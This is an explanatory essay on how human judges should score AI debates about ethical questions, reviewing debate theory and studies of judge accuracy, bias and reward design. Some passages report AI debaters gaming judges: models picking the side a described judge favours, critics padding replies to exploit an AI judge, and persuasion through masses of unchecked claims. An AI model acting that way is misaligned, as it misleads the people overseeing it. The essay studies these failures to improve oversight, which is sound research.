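# What human judges should reward in AI debates on ethical questions

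## How AI debate works and why moral questions lack an answer key

AI debate is a way of supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor couldn't settle alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for different answers to the same question. A person, the judge, reads the exchange and scores it. (A model that does this in a person's place is an AI judge.) A developer can use the scores as rewards to train the debaters. Training makes a model do more of whatever raised its reward, so what the debaters learn depends heavily on the criterion, the rule the judge uses to score them.

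Much of today's AI training relies on people rating a model's answers, and people rate answers poorly when they can't follow them. In a debate, an opponent rewarded for exposing flaws could do part of the checking for them. Researchers have mostly tested debate on questions with a ground truth, an agreed correct answer against which they can check the verdict. Moral questions have no such answer, so anyone who runs a debate about one has to justify the judging criterion in some other way.

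### The rules of the game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the simplest version of AI debate. Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then reads everything and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater gains exactly what the other loses, so neither has any reason to leave a bad argument unchallenged.

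"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing a holiday. One debater says Alaska, the other says Bali, and the judge at first prefers Bali. The first debater replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears nothing about beaches or the weather in Alaska in February, but with strong debaters that shouldn't matter. Each will have chosen the arguments that hold up best against the other's best replies, so this one exchange stands in for all the others they could have had. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two professionals is better at Go from one game, without understanding the moves.

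Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem needs. They treat the judge, H, as a quick procedure that reads some text and returns true or false. If a single AI system answers a question q, it succeeds when there is some answer x that the judge accepts, written ∃x H(q, x). If there is also an opponent, the judge must accept x whatever reply y the opponent gives, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further round adds another layer to the formula. With enough rounds and perfect play, debate can solve every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains whatever a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks proposed answers can reach the class NP, which most theorists think is much smaller. In principle, then, a modest judge can oversee debaters far more capable than itself.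 But the proof uses a judge chosen to suit the problem, one that is right by construction about the small question left at the end, and nobody can choose a human judge that way.

Training works by self-play. One model argues both sides over many games, and the developer adjusts it towards the statements that won, so both sides improve at the same rate. The scheme rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar's story has to fit everything the judge can check, and the opponent only has to find one place where it doesn't. If the claim holds, honest argument wins between strong players, and training moves the model towards it without anyone giving the model a definition of honesty. Irving and colleagues present this as an empirical claim that has to be tested in each setting.

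In their design, each debater picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Many later experiments instead assign each debater a side, which guarantees that they disagree.

The judge can name a winner or give a graded score. Under a win-or-lose rule, a debater that is behind has reason to gamble on something misleading, so the 2018 paper also considers letting the judge give one debater any score a between −1 and 1 and the other −a. Another graded version uses the judge's credence c, which is how likely the judge thinks an answer is to be right, from 0 to 1. The debater defending that answer receives c and its opponent receives 1 − c. The two scores always add up to 1, so the debaters have the same incentives as in a zero-sum game.

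### Testing debate where the answer is known

Irving and Askell (2019) explain in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* why debate is hard to test. It is meant for questions that have no other source of truth, because developers would simply train on such a source if they had one. But without one, nobody can measure whether a debate reached the correct answer. Irving and Askell therefore propose starting with questions where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge doesn't. The false answer has to be plausible, the debaters have to know more than the judge, and the judge needs at least a few facts to check.

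The first experiment, in the 2018 paper, used images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the image and each claimed a digit, but one claim was false. They took turns revealing single pixels to an AI judge until it had six. When given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit at the start and won if the judge made any wrong guess.

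Debates in ordinary language came later. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave debaters a story that the judges couldn't see. Debate raised human judges' accuracy on questions about the story from 60% to 88%, and AI judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%.

A hidden text gives debaters a rather unusual advantage, since they can quote from it. In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate without one in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They ran five experiments with 507 people on ten little-known developments in science and technology, each divided into ten subtopics. For each subtopic, they wrote one true and one false statement. Two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements, each with three turns of at most 100 words.

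The study also controlled the judges' prior beliefs, so that about half held a false general belief about the topic and half a true one. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also accept that US policy on them in the 1970s amounted to exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market. Each judge chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. In a comparison condition, the judge instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

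| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after | p, corrected for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| One judge, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| One judge, debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Group of judges, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | .028 |
| Group of judges, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | .028 |

Debate helped modestly. Single judges went from below the 50% expected from guessing between two statements to somewhat above it. The voting figures come from the same debates, pooled afterwards. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

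*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests when debate helps AI judges. On programming and logic problems, one model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the judge tended to summarise the objections as if they were testimony. Five pairings is a small sample, and the study does not show whether the pattern holds where no program can check the answer.

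A controversial question can still have an answer key. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges with opposed beliefs about COVID-19 and gave them claims that experts had already checked against the scientific literature. The experimenters could therefore mark the judges' verdicts right or wrong.

### What a moral question takes away

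Now suppose a hospital has too few ventilators, and the question is whether it may take one from a patient who is unlikely to survive and give it to one who is likely to. Debater A says yes and debater B says no. The judge's credence in yes is 0.40 before the debate, 0.70 just after it and 0.55 a week later.

With the question about supersonic aircraft, the experimenter can check whether the debate helped by looking up the answer. On the moral question, the rise to 0.70 could be progress, or it could be A talking the judge into a mistake, and the three numbers would be the same either way. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the answer key, so it can't be computed without one. Researchers can still measure how often each side wins, how far credences move, whether the movement lasts and whether judges agree with one another, but any of these could increase while judgment got worse.

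Parts of the ventilator question do have a ground truth. The two patients' chances of survival are a medical matter, and if A exaggerates them, B can expose it, much as the honest player exposed a false digit. But even if the debaters agree on the medical facts, they can still disagree about whether a patient already on the machine has a claim to it that outweighs the other patient's better odds. The judge can't settle that by checking a final fact, as they could by checking a pixel in the digit debate. The complexity argument depends on a judge who is right about whatever remains at the end, which here is the moral question itself.

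Irving and colleagues anticipated some of this. They thought a person could easily believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for "complex moral questions", and they asked whether arguments can move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. They also worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. Researchers can measure that bias on any subject, but to say that the original sentiment was wrong, they need a standard for what is morally right.

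Even the term "the honest side" becomes ambiguous. On a factual question, it means the side with the true answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) object that a debater is lying only if it believes its claim is false. A debater convinced of a falsehood may defend it as well as its opponent defends the truth, which would undercut the hope that lies are easier to refute. They counted a model's stance as a belief if it stayed the same when they reworded the question. Only 145 of 300 moral and other subjective questions passed that test for all four of their models, so honesty in this second sense is also hard to measure.

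The two meanings of honesty lead to different tests in the ventilator case. If honesty means arguing for the true answer, deciding whether A is the honest side requires answering the question under debate. If it means arguing for what the debater believes, researchers can ask the model for its view before the debate starts. Under self-play, A and B are the same model, so if it has a settled view, one of them is arguing against it. Researchers learn something useful about the model this way, but not which answer about ventilators is right, because the model's sincere view may be wrong.

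One candidate for the missing answer key is what people would say under better conditions. Irving and Askell observe that people answer badly because they have biases, lack knowledge and can think only so long and so hard. An aligned system, on this definition, gives the answer people would give if they had their biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call that end state reflective equilibrium.

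The definition gives a target for the judge's credences of 0.70 and 0.55, but nobody can put a real judge in that condition and measure the resulting credence. Irving and Askell aren't sure that the idea is well defined for actual humans, whose moral judgments come from a messy mixture of processes in which reasoning plays a limited part. They also expect people and cultures to go on disagreeing even at equilibrium. Where disagreement persists, they would have an AI system choose something reasonable on either view, or wait and let people deliberate further. They grant that some choices can't wait. The ventilator decision is one of these, because leaving the machine where it is means doing what B recommends.

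They also describe debate as an amplifier of the judge's tendencies. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust will do better with debaters who point the bias out, but a judge who enjoys having a prejudice confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it, and training will make them do it more. A threshold of ability may separate these cases. Researchers can look for it on factual questions by checking verdicts against the correct answers, but on moral questions they can't tell which side of it a judge is on.

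The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran into the same gap in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). It broke the argument that a debate-trained system is safe into separate claims and considered what evidence would support each. One assumption is "good human input", meaning that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones, where many judges err in the same direction, would not. In mathematics, experimenters can compare judges with the ground truth, though UK AISI warns that good results there may not carry over to subjects without one. In those subjects, experimenters can look for known biases but may miss unknown ones. The sketch covers questions about AI research and development and excludes questions that involve value judgements, so it does not apply to the ventilator case.

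### Three questions for any criterion

Without an answer key, a criterion for judging moral debates has to be justified in another way, starting with what it is meant to track. Suppose the judge's credence straight after the debate is 0.70 for debater A's answer and 0.30 for debater B's. Rewarding the debaters by those numbers treats the judge's immediate view as a guide to the right answer. Using the judge's credences a week later, say 0.55 and 0.45, gives more weight to whatever still persuades the judge by then. Scores for the quality of the arguments would not depend on either set of credences, and B's might be higher.

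Judges should also be able to apply the criterion reliably. Two judges who read the same transcript should give similar scores, and features unrelated to the criterion shouldn't change them. This is hard for people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about a detective story. Judges named the true culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing him spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second.

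The final question is how a debater could game the criterion, which means raising the score without doing better at what the criterion was meant to measure. This can happen without malice, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. But it isn't inevitable. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that, on mathematics problems, an opposing critic made a model less prone to exploit an AI judge's errors.

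The detective stories show how debaters could game human judges. Liu and colleagues had models rewrite one side's speeches to use one of four rhetorical devices: jargon, padding, a logical fallacy, or an opening that anchors the reader on a favourable fact. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Across the four devices, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, though the data were too thin to establish the effect of any one device. Only 30% of judges could tell which side had been rewritten, and those who could were less likely to vote for it. The experimenters told the models which devices to use and kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the study shows that human judges are vulnerable to such tricks but not how often training would produce them.

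Part of this test carries over to moral questions. Researchers can add jargon to A's case in half the transcripts and to B's in the other half. If the judges' credence that the ventilator should be taken away shifts toward whichever side has the jargon, the criterion rewards jargon, and researchers can detect this without an answer key. If their credence doesn't shift this way, one way of gaming the criterion has failed, but the judges may still be wrong about the ventilator.

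## Rewarding the side the judge finally takes

The simplest criterion is to reward winning. The judge reads the debate and says which answer now seems right, and the debater that argued for it gets the higher score. This is a verdict reward, a score that depends only on which side the judge finally favours and how strongly. Kenton and colleagues used one to train models on mathematics problems. An AI judge voted eight separate times on each solution. If six votes went to the model that proposed the solution, that model received 0.75 and its critic received 0.25.

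### Two ways to pay for a verdict

In the ventilator debate, the judge's credence that the hospital may take the machine rose from 0.40 to 0.70. If the developer rewards final credence, debater A receives 0.70 and debater B receives 0.30. If the developer instead rewards movement, which is each side's final credence minus its starting credence, A receives 0.70 − 0.40 = +0.30 and B receives 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30.

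When the developer assigns the sides, these two forms give the debaters the same incentives. The judge reported the 0.40 before the debate began, so neither debater can change it, and the movement score is the final score minus a constant. Raising the final credence from 0.70 to 0.75 earns A an extra 0.05 under either form, whether A does it with an argument or a trick.

The forms of reward create different incentives when a debater can choose its side. Suppose the judge starts with a credence of about 0.40 in yes, and the debater expects an even contest that leaves the judge roughly there. If the reward is the judge's final credence in the debater's side, arguing yes will score about 0.40 and arguing no about 0.60, so the debater should argue no. It can work this out by guessing which way the judge leans, without any view about medical ethics. If the reward is how far the judge moves toward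 the debater's side, both choices score about zero, so agreeing with the judge gives no advantage.

Movement has its own distortion, though. Evidence acts on odds. A judge who goes from 0.40 to 0.70 has gone from odds of 2 to 3 to odds of 7 to 3, which multiplies them by 3.5. The same strength of argument earns very different amounts depending on where the judge began:

| Credence before | Credence after, if the odds rise 3.5 times | Paid by final credence | Paid by movement |
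|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.28 | +0.18 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 | +0.07 |

Suppose a judge starts out 90% sure of one side, and a debater expects to outargue its opponent by this margin. If the debater is rewarded for the judge's final credence in its side, it should argue for the side the judge already favors, where it would score 0.97. If it is rewarded for how far it moves the judge, it should argue for the other side, where it would score 0.18 instead of the 0.07 it would get for the favored side. Under both rules, its best choice depends on the judge's starting view and not on which side is right.

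If the judge follows the rules of probability, their starting credence is already the average of the credences they expect to end up with. So a debater can expect to move the judge toward its side only if it knows something the judge doesn't. That might be a good argument the judge hasn't heard or a weakness in how this judge responds to arguments, and a debater rewarded for moving the judge gets the same reward for using either one.

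### Why pay by verdict at all

Rewarding the side the judge finally takes is attractive mainly because it leaves the moral question to the judge. Every other criterion requires someone to decide in advance what good moral judgment looks like, and that person's views then shape the training. With this reward, a judge who thinks a hospital owes something special to a patient it has already begun to treat can decide the debate on that basis, without having to follow a scoring guide.

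This method is also simple and takes little effort. The judge gives one number, which they would probably have formed anyway, and researchers can easily average the numbers from several judges or check whether the judges agree.

The third argument is that tricks might cancel out between equally able opponents, which self-play provides, so that the verdict depends on the merits. If A can sway the judge with jargon, B can use jargon too, or point out that A's jargon is empty.

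I find the appeal to the judge's authority weaker than the other two, and the reason is worth spelling out.

Deferring to someone's opinion is different from rewarding a skilled advocate for changing it. A developer who asked the judge without holding a debate would get 0.40. The debaters helped raise that to 0.70, and whether the 0.70 deserves more deference depends on how they did it.

### When debaters can pick the popular side

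Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose their own answers. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied what models do when given that choice. They used 250 moral scenarios and dilemmas and 50 contentious questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its view. The debates used only the 145 questions on which every model's view stayed the same when the question was reworded.

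Before a debate, the researchers told a model that its goal was to convince the judge, described the judge, and asked which side it wanted to defend. They wrote each description to clash with the model's own view. For example, a model that put duty above retribution faced a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge would like. Without the description, the models rarely switched, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

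The prospect of an opponent didn't reliably discourage this. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in sessions with a single adviser and no opponent, but the two OpenAI models switched more often before debates.

The researchers only told these models to win, without training them on a verdict reward, and the models still agreed with the judge to improve their chances. Training on the judge's final credence would presumably strengthen this habit. Under self-play, it could also remove the disagreement from the debate, because two copies of one model that see the same judge will tend to pick the same side. In the ventilator case, both would argue no, and the judge would never hear the case for yes. Assigning the sides prevents this, but it sometimes makes a model argue against its own view.

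### Whether equal opponents cancel each other's tricks

The debates show several advantages that have little to do with the merits. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged all of them. It had no persona, regardless of what the debaters had read about it, and its instructions were to stay objective. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words.

A verdict depends partly on how skilled the debaters are. When both debaters wrote their turns at the same time, o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 80% of debates. Each model had argued both sides of every question, so o3 can't have won by getting the better positions. The researchers also gave the models Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Under this system, a debater rated E₁ beats one rated E₂ with probability 1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)). With o3 at 110.7 and Gemini at −88.3, the formula gives o3 a 76% chance of winning. Self-play removes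 this particular advantage because the same model argues both sides.

Rewarding the side the judge finally takes doesn't remove the effect of speaking order. In a second set of debates, the models took turns, so the second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest argument and always had the last word. Each pair of models held 290 of these debates. Without an order effect, the second speaker should have won about 145, but in five of the six pairings the second speaker won far more than chance would explain.

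Liu and colleagues' human judges, by contrast, seemed to favour whoever spoke first. But each of the four detective stories kept the same speaking order throughout, so some of this apparent preference may come from the stories. Developers can run each debate in both orders and average the scores. They can also have both debaters write at once. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* because of the earlier result.

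The 2025 study also found that all four models won more often when they defended the view they held. Carro and colleagues read this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. There is a plainer explanation. On many of the 145 questions, most people and most models would accept the same answer. One asks whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have. When the judge model ruled on the same question 24 times, with different debaters, it picked the same side 84.5% of the time on average, where 50% would be an even split. If the debaters and the judge share a view, whoever defends that view will tend to win, sincerely or not. (A different AI judge, asked to compare single arguments for clarity and relevance, preferred the ones that models wrote against their own views.)

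If sincerity does give a debater an advantage, the side the model already believes would start ahead on every question under self-play, and rewarding the side the judge picks would reinforce the model's existing views. That is good if those views are right, but the debate was supposed to test whether they are.

Liu and colleagues' experiment on rhetorical tricks is not quite a direct test of cancelling. The researchers rewrote one side to add jargon or a fallacy but left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never responded to the trick. The experiment shows that a trick works when nobody answers it. A live opponent might have exposed or copied it.

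Kenton and colleagues come closer, because they trained one model to play both the proposer and the critic. With debate, the model's peak accuracy was about two percentage points higher than with training on the judge's votes alone, and the judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer. But in early runs the critic's replies grew longer and longer until it won almost every time, because the AI judge favoured length. This happened even though the proposer, being the same model, was equally capable. Limiting critiques to 150 words restored the balance. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some such way. They also concede that a short critique has less room for nuance, which matters more in ethics than in a dispute about an equation.

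Some tricks on moral questions are also more available to one side. Debater B can describe the patient on the ventilator, the family at the bedside and the doctor's hand on the switch. Debater A can describe the other patient, but a death from waiting is harder to picture than a death that somebody causes. Even if the debaters were equally skilled, B would have more vivid detail to use. That vividness may point to something morally important about taking a machine away, or it may not, and the developer can't tell which from the final credence.

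### Judges who start with strong views

A verdict reward also depends on judges being willing to change their minds. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people and chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated the claim. In another 448, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right half the time. Judges could ask questions in both kinds of session.

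| Judges | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Both groups gained about seven points from debate. Its advantage over a single adviser was clear for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points, but the sceptics' 4.7-point difference could be chance (p = 0.2). Much of the benefit came from judges keeping answers that were already right. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with an adviser and 8.6% of debates. When the adviser argued against a mainstream judge whose initial answer was right, the judge kept that answer only 39.5% of the time.

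Debate also brought judges' confidence closer to their accuracy. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the truth, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after sessions with an adviser (lower is better). Judges were still overconfident, especially when they said they were more than 80% sure.

The researchers repeated the experiment with AI judges that imitated the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew who they were addressing and 77.3% when they didn't. Knowing the judge did no visible harm in this experiment, where the researchers assigned the sides. In the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, the harm came from letting models choose a side after reading about the judge.

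These results are encouraging for the use of verdicts as rewards on factual questions. If Rahman and colleagues had rewarded the debaters according to the human judges' verdicts, the true side would have won about seven debates in ten. But they needed an answer key to tell good changes of mind from bad ones, and the ventilator question has no answer key.

Judges' resistance to changing their answers after a debate might carry over to ethical questions. Mainstream judges changed their answers less often after a debate (24.1%) than after hearing one adviser (38.3%). That resistance protects a judge who is right, but it could equally protect a moral prejudice. The nearest evidence on whether debate can correct such a prejudice comes from judges who were strongly confident in a wrong answer. They corrected it a third of the time after a debate and 41.9% of the time after hearing a single adviser,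 a difference that may be due to chance.

### What an honest judge fails to teach

The problems so far have come from judges who respond to the wrong things. But even a judge who weighs everything correctly and reports an honest credence may teach the debaters very little.

Suppose A says that no patient has ever recovered after three weeks on a ventilator, and B shows that this is false. An honest judge may lower their credence in yes only from 0.70 to 0.68, since A's conclusion could still be right for other reasons. B then gains only 0.02 for exposing the falsehood, and A loses the same amount. Early in training, when both debaters argue badly, catching each other's errors is a large part of what they have to learn, but they get little reward for it if the judge reports honest credences. The problem is worse on familiar moral questions, because the judge has already heard most of the good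 arguments.

The problem is worse when a question is too big for the judge to follow. For example, a judge who can add only two numbers might have to decide a debate about the sum of a long list. The intended strategy is for one debater to split the list in half and state the sum of each half. The opponent picks the half it disputes, and the first debater splits that half the same way, until they reach a pair that the judge can add. The judge checks only that pair, and nobody tests the remaining claims. A judge who doesn't already trust the procedure has therefore learned almost nothing about the total and has no honest reason to favour the debater that split the list, since splitting it has only given the opponent more to attack.

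A judge who trusts the procedure creates the reverse problem. In some designs, one debater picks its answer first and the other has to oppose it. If the first debater is usually right, the judge will come to treat objections as probable lies and discount even the good ones.

The usual remedy is to ask the judge for something other than a credence. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge punish a misleading statement once the opponent has exposed it, even if this leaves the original question open. Under another rule, the judge assumes that a debater could have defended any claim its opponent didn't challenge, and decides the debate on the one claim they dispute. Either rule would properly reward B for catching A's falsehood. But the score would no longer be the judge's own view of the ventilator question, and respect for that view was the main reason for choosing a verdict reward. The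 second rule also works only if the judge can settle the disputed claim. In the ventilator case, the debaters may end up disputing whether a patient has a claim to a machine already in use, which is no easier to settle than the original question.

Kenton and colleagues' training succeeded with plain verdicts, so a weak signal may still be useful. A reward of 0.02 in the right direction can add up over many thousands of debates. They also tried training a critic to persuade the AI judge of the known right answer. The critic learned slowly, and they suspect that the judge was too noisy and too hard to persuade to reward good critiques consistently. The bigger worry is that these small rewards for good argument compete with larger rewards for other things.

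### Persuasion by volume

One of those other things seems to be the amount of information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. This is close to rewarding a debater for how far the judge's view moves, and the questions had no answer key.

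The AI systems changed people's views more than any group of humans the researchers tested. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and earned bonuses for doing well. The AI moved people's views 4.6 points more than they did. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

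The researchers then looked for the source of the AI's advantage. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since been coached fell from 4.1 points to 0.0. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, down from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of these claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much people changed their views.

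Accuracy seemed to matter much less. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (75%), and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false.

The experiment can't separate the effects of length and speed, because the limit changed both, and the link with the number of claims is a correlation. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade by giving information, which may partly explain why information mattered so much. But the same pattern appeared among the human persuaders, who had no such instruction.

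None of these conversations had an opponent, which limits what they show about debate. An opposing AI could have made just as many claims and pointed out the false ones. With equal word limits, neither side could say more than the other, and the COVID-19 experiment suggests that an opponent protects people from a misleading adviser. Many debate judges only read a transcript, which may persuade them less than a conversation would. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model.

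The conversations do show which behaviour a verdict reward is likely to reinforce. If more claims move judges further, and judges can't tell which claims are false, training will favour debaters that make many claims, and the opponent will have to do all the checking. Refuting a claim usually takes more words than making it, so an opponent with the same word limit can't answer all of them. A tight limit helps by forcing both debaters to choose which points to make, though even the restricted AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters.

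Most of the change in views was also temporary. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so rewarding the immediate verdict would mostly have rewarded changes of mind that didn't last.

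## Asking judges again later, or after deliberation

If most of the change that a debater causes in a judge's view fades within months, a developer can wait before rewarding it. The judge still decides the moral question, which is the main attraction of a verdict reward, and the later verdict may be closer to what the judge would think after ideal reflection.

### What the debaters earn

In the simplest version, the developer ignores the judge's immediate verdict and scores the debaters on one given a fixed time later. In the ventilator case, the judge's credence in yes is 0.55 after a week, so debater A receives 0.55 and debater B receives 0.45. The developer can also ask several times and average the answers, so that the score doesn't depend on the judge's state of mind on one day. Or the judge can talk the debate over with other judges before answering. If two colleagues lean towards no,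 for example, the discussion might leave the judge at 0.50.

| Verdict the developer uses | A's final credence score | B's final credence score | A's score for movement from 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the debate | 0.70 | 0.30 | +0.30 |
| A week later | 0.55 | 0.45 | +0.15 |
| Average of those two | 0.625 | 0.375 | +0.225 |
| After discussion | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.10 |

Basing the reward on the judge's credence a week later changes which arguments are worth making. Suppose A has room for one more point. A sound argument would raise the judge's credence by 0.10, of which 0.08 would remain after a week. An emotional appeal would raise it by 0.15, but only 0.02 would remain. A should make the appeal if the developer rewards it for the judge's credence right after the debate, and the argument if the developer uses the credence a week later. I chose the numbers assuming that sound arguments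 have longer-lasting effects than unsound ones, and the delay only helps if that is true.

### How much moral judgments move on their own

People change their moral judgments from week to week even when nobody has tried to persuade them, so the fall from 0.70 to 0.55 may not all be persuasion wearing off. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. People rated on a seven-point scale whether the agent should do it, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.66, where 1 would mean that people's ratings kept the same positions relative to one another. About 49% of ratings changed, by nearly two points on average, and 14% crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not".

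If we convert that scale to run from 0 to 1 and count unchanged ratings as changes of zero, the average change is about 0.16, close to the 0.15 fall in the ventilator judge's credence. The conversion is rough because these ratings aren't credences, but it suggests that a developer can learn almost nothing from one judge's change over a week. With about 30 judges, the random changes would mostly cancel out, and the average would have a standard error of about 0.05, small enough to detect a real fall of 0.15.

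The evidence suggests that people mostly didn't change their ratings because they had thought more about the dilemmas. In a third round, people who had already changed a rating had about three times the odds of changing it again, whereas a considered change of mind should usually last. People who reported changing their minds through thought or discussion accounted for only about a sixth of the changes. Some of the rest may be measurement error. Ratings of the dilemmas don't seem to be unusually unstable, because Rehren (2020) found similar stability in answers to two general questionnaires about morality.

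*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the ventilator case. It asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with six pairs of patients repeated in every session. In the larger of two experiments, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. On the three pairs where almost everyone agreed, people chose the patient they usually chose about 99% of the time. On the three contested pairs, this fell to between 86% and 88%. Only five people never changed their answer on any pair.

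On one contested pair of patients, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it, so haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. They changed their answers most when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally. Developers will mostly want debates about contested questions, where a judge's answers are least consistent.

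### What averaging can fix

Random wavering favours neither debater, so it mainly slows training down. Averaging several answers from the same judge reduces it. Suppose each answer is the judge's settled view plus some random noise. A correlation of 0.66 between two answers then means that settled differences between people account for 66% of the variance in single answers, and noise for the other 34%. Averaging *k* answers leaves the settled part alone and divides the variance of the noise by *k*. The reliability of the average, which is how well it would correlate with a second average made in the same way, is therefore

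0.66 / (0.66 + 0.34/*k*).

Psychologists usually write this as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of answers and *r* is the reliability of one answer, and call it the Spearman-Brown formula. With *r* = 0.66, it gives about 0.85 for three answers and 0.95 for ten.

The formula assumes that the noise in one answer is independent of the noise in the next. A judge who remembers last week's answer may repeat it, in which case three answers contain less information than the formula implies. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between rounds to make the dilemmas harder to recognise, and Boerstler and colleagues swapped the patients' positions on the screen. A debate that the judge has already read is harder to disguise.

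Reliable judgments can also be wrong. A judge who never stops believing that hospitals should put members of one religion first is perfectly reliable. Averaging a judge's answers also preserves any lasting effect the debate has had on the judge's view. If A invents a statistic and the judge goes on believing it, it will affect all three answers and their average. If every judge's credence fell by exactly 0.15 over the week, the correlation between the two sets of answers would still be 1, so developers also need to look at the average change.

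### Whether waiting improves a verdict

A delay might also improve the verdict by giving the judge time to think. Corral and Rutchick (2023) tested a very short delay in *The effects of explicit reasoning on moral judgements*. They used two forms of the trolley problem, in which killing one person saves several. The "footbridge" form provokes stronger intuitions than the "switch" form. In two of their four experiments, some people waited two minutes before judging, and others first reasoned against their own view.

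Waiting alone did not change people's judgments. Reasoning against their own view led them to less typical judgments, mostly in the switch form, and the effect was strongest when a two-minute wait followed the reasoning. A two-minute wait is weak evidence about a week-long one, and a less typical judgment isn't necessarily better. Still, the result suggests that a delay helps little unless judges spend some of it considering the opposing case. A debate already presents that case, but the developer could also ask judges to write down the best argument against their current view before they answer again.

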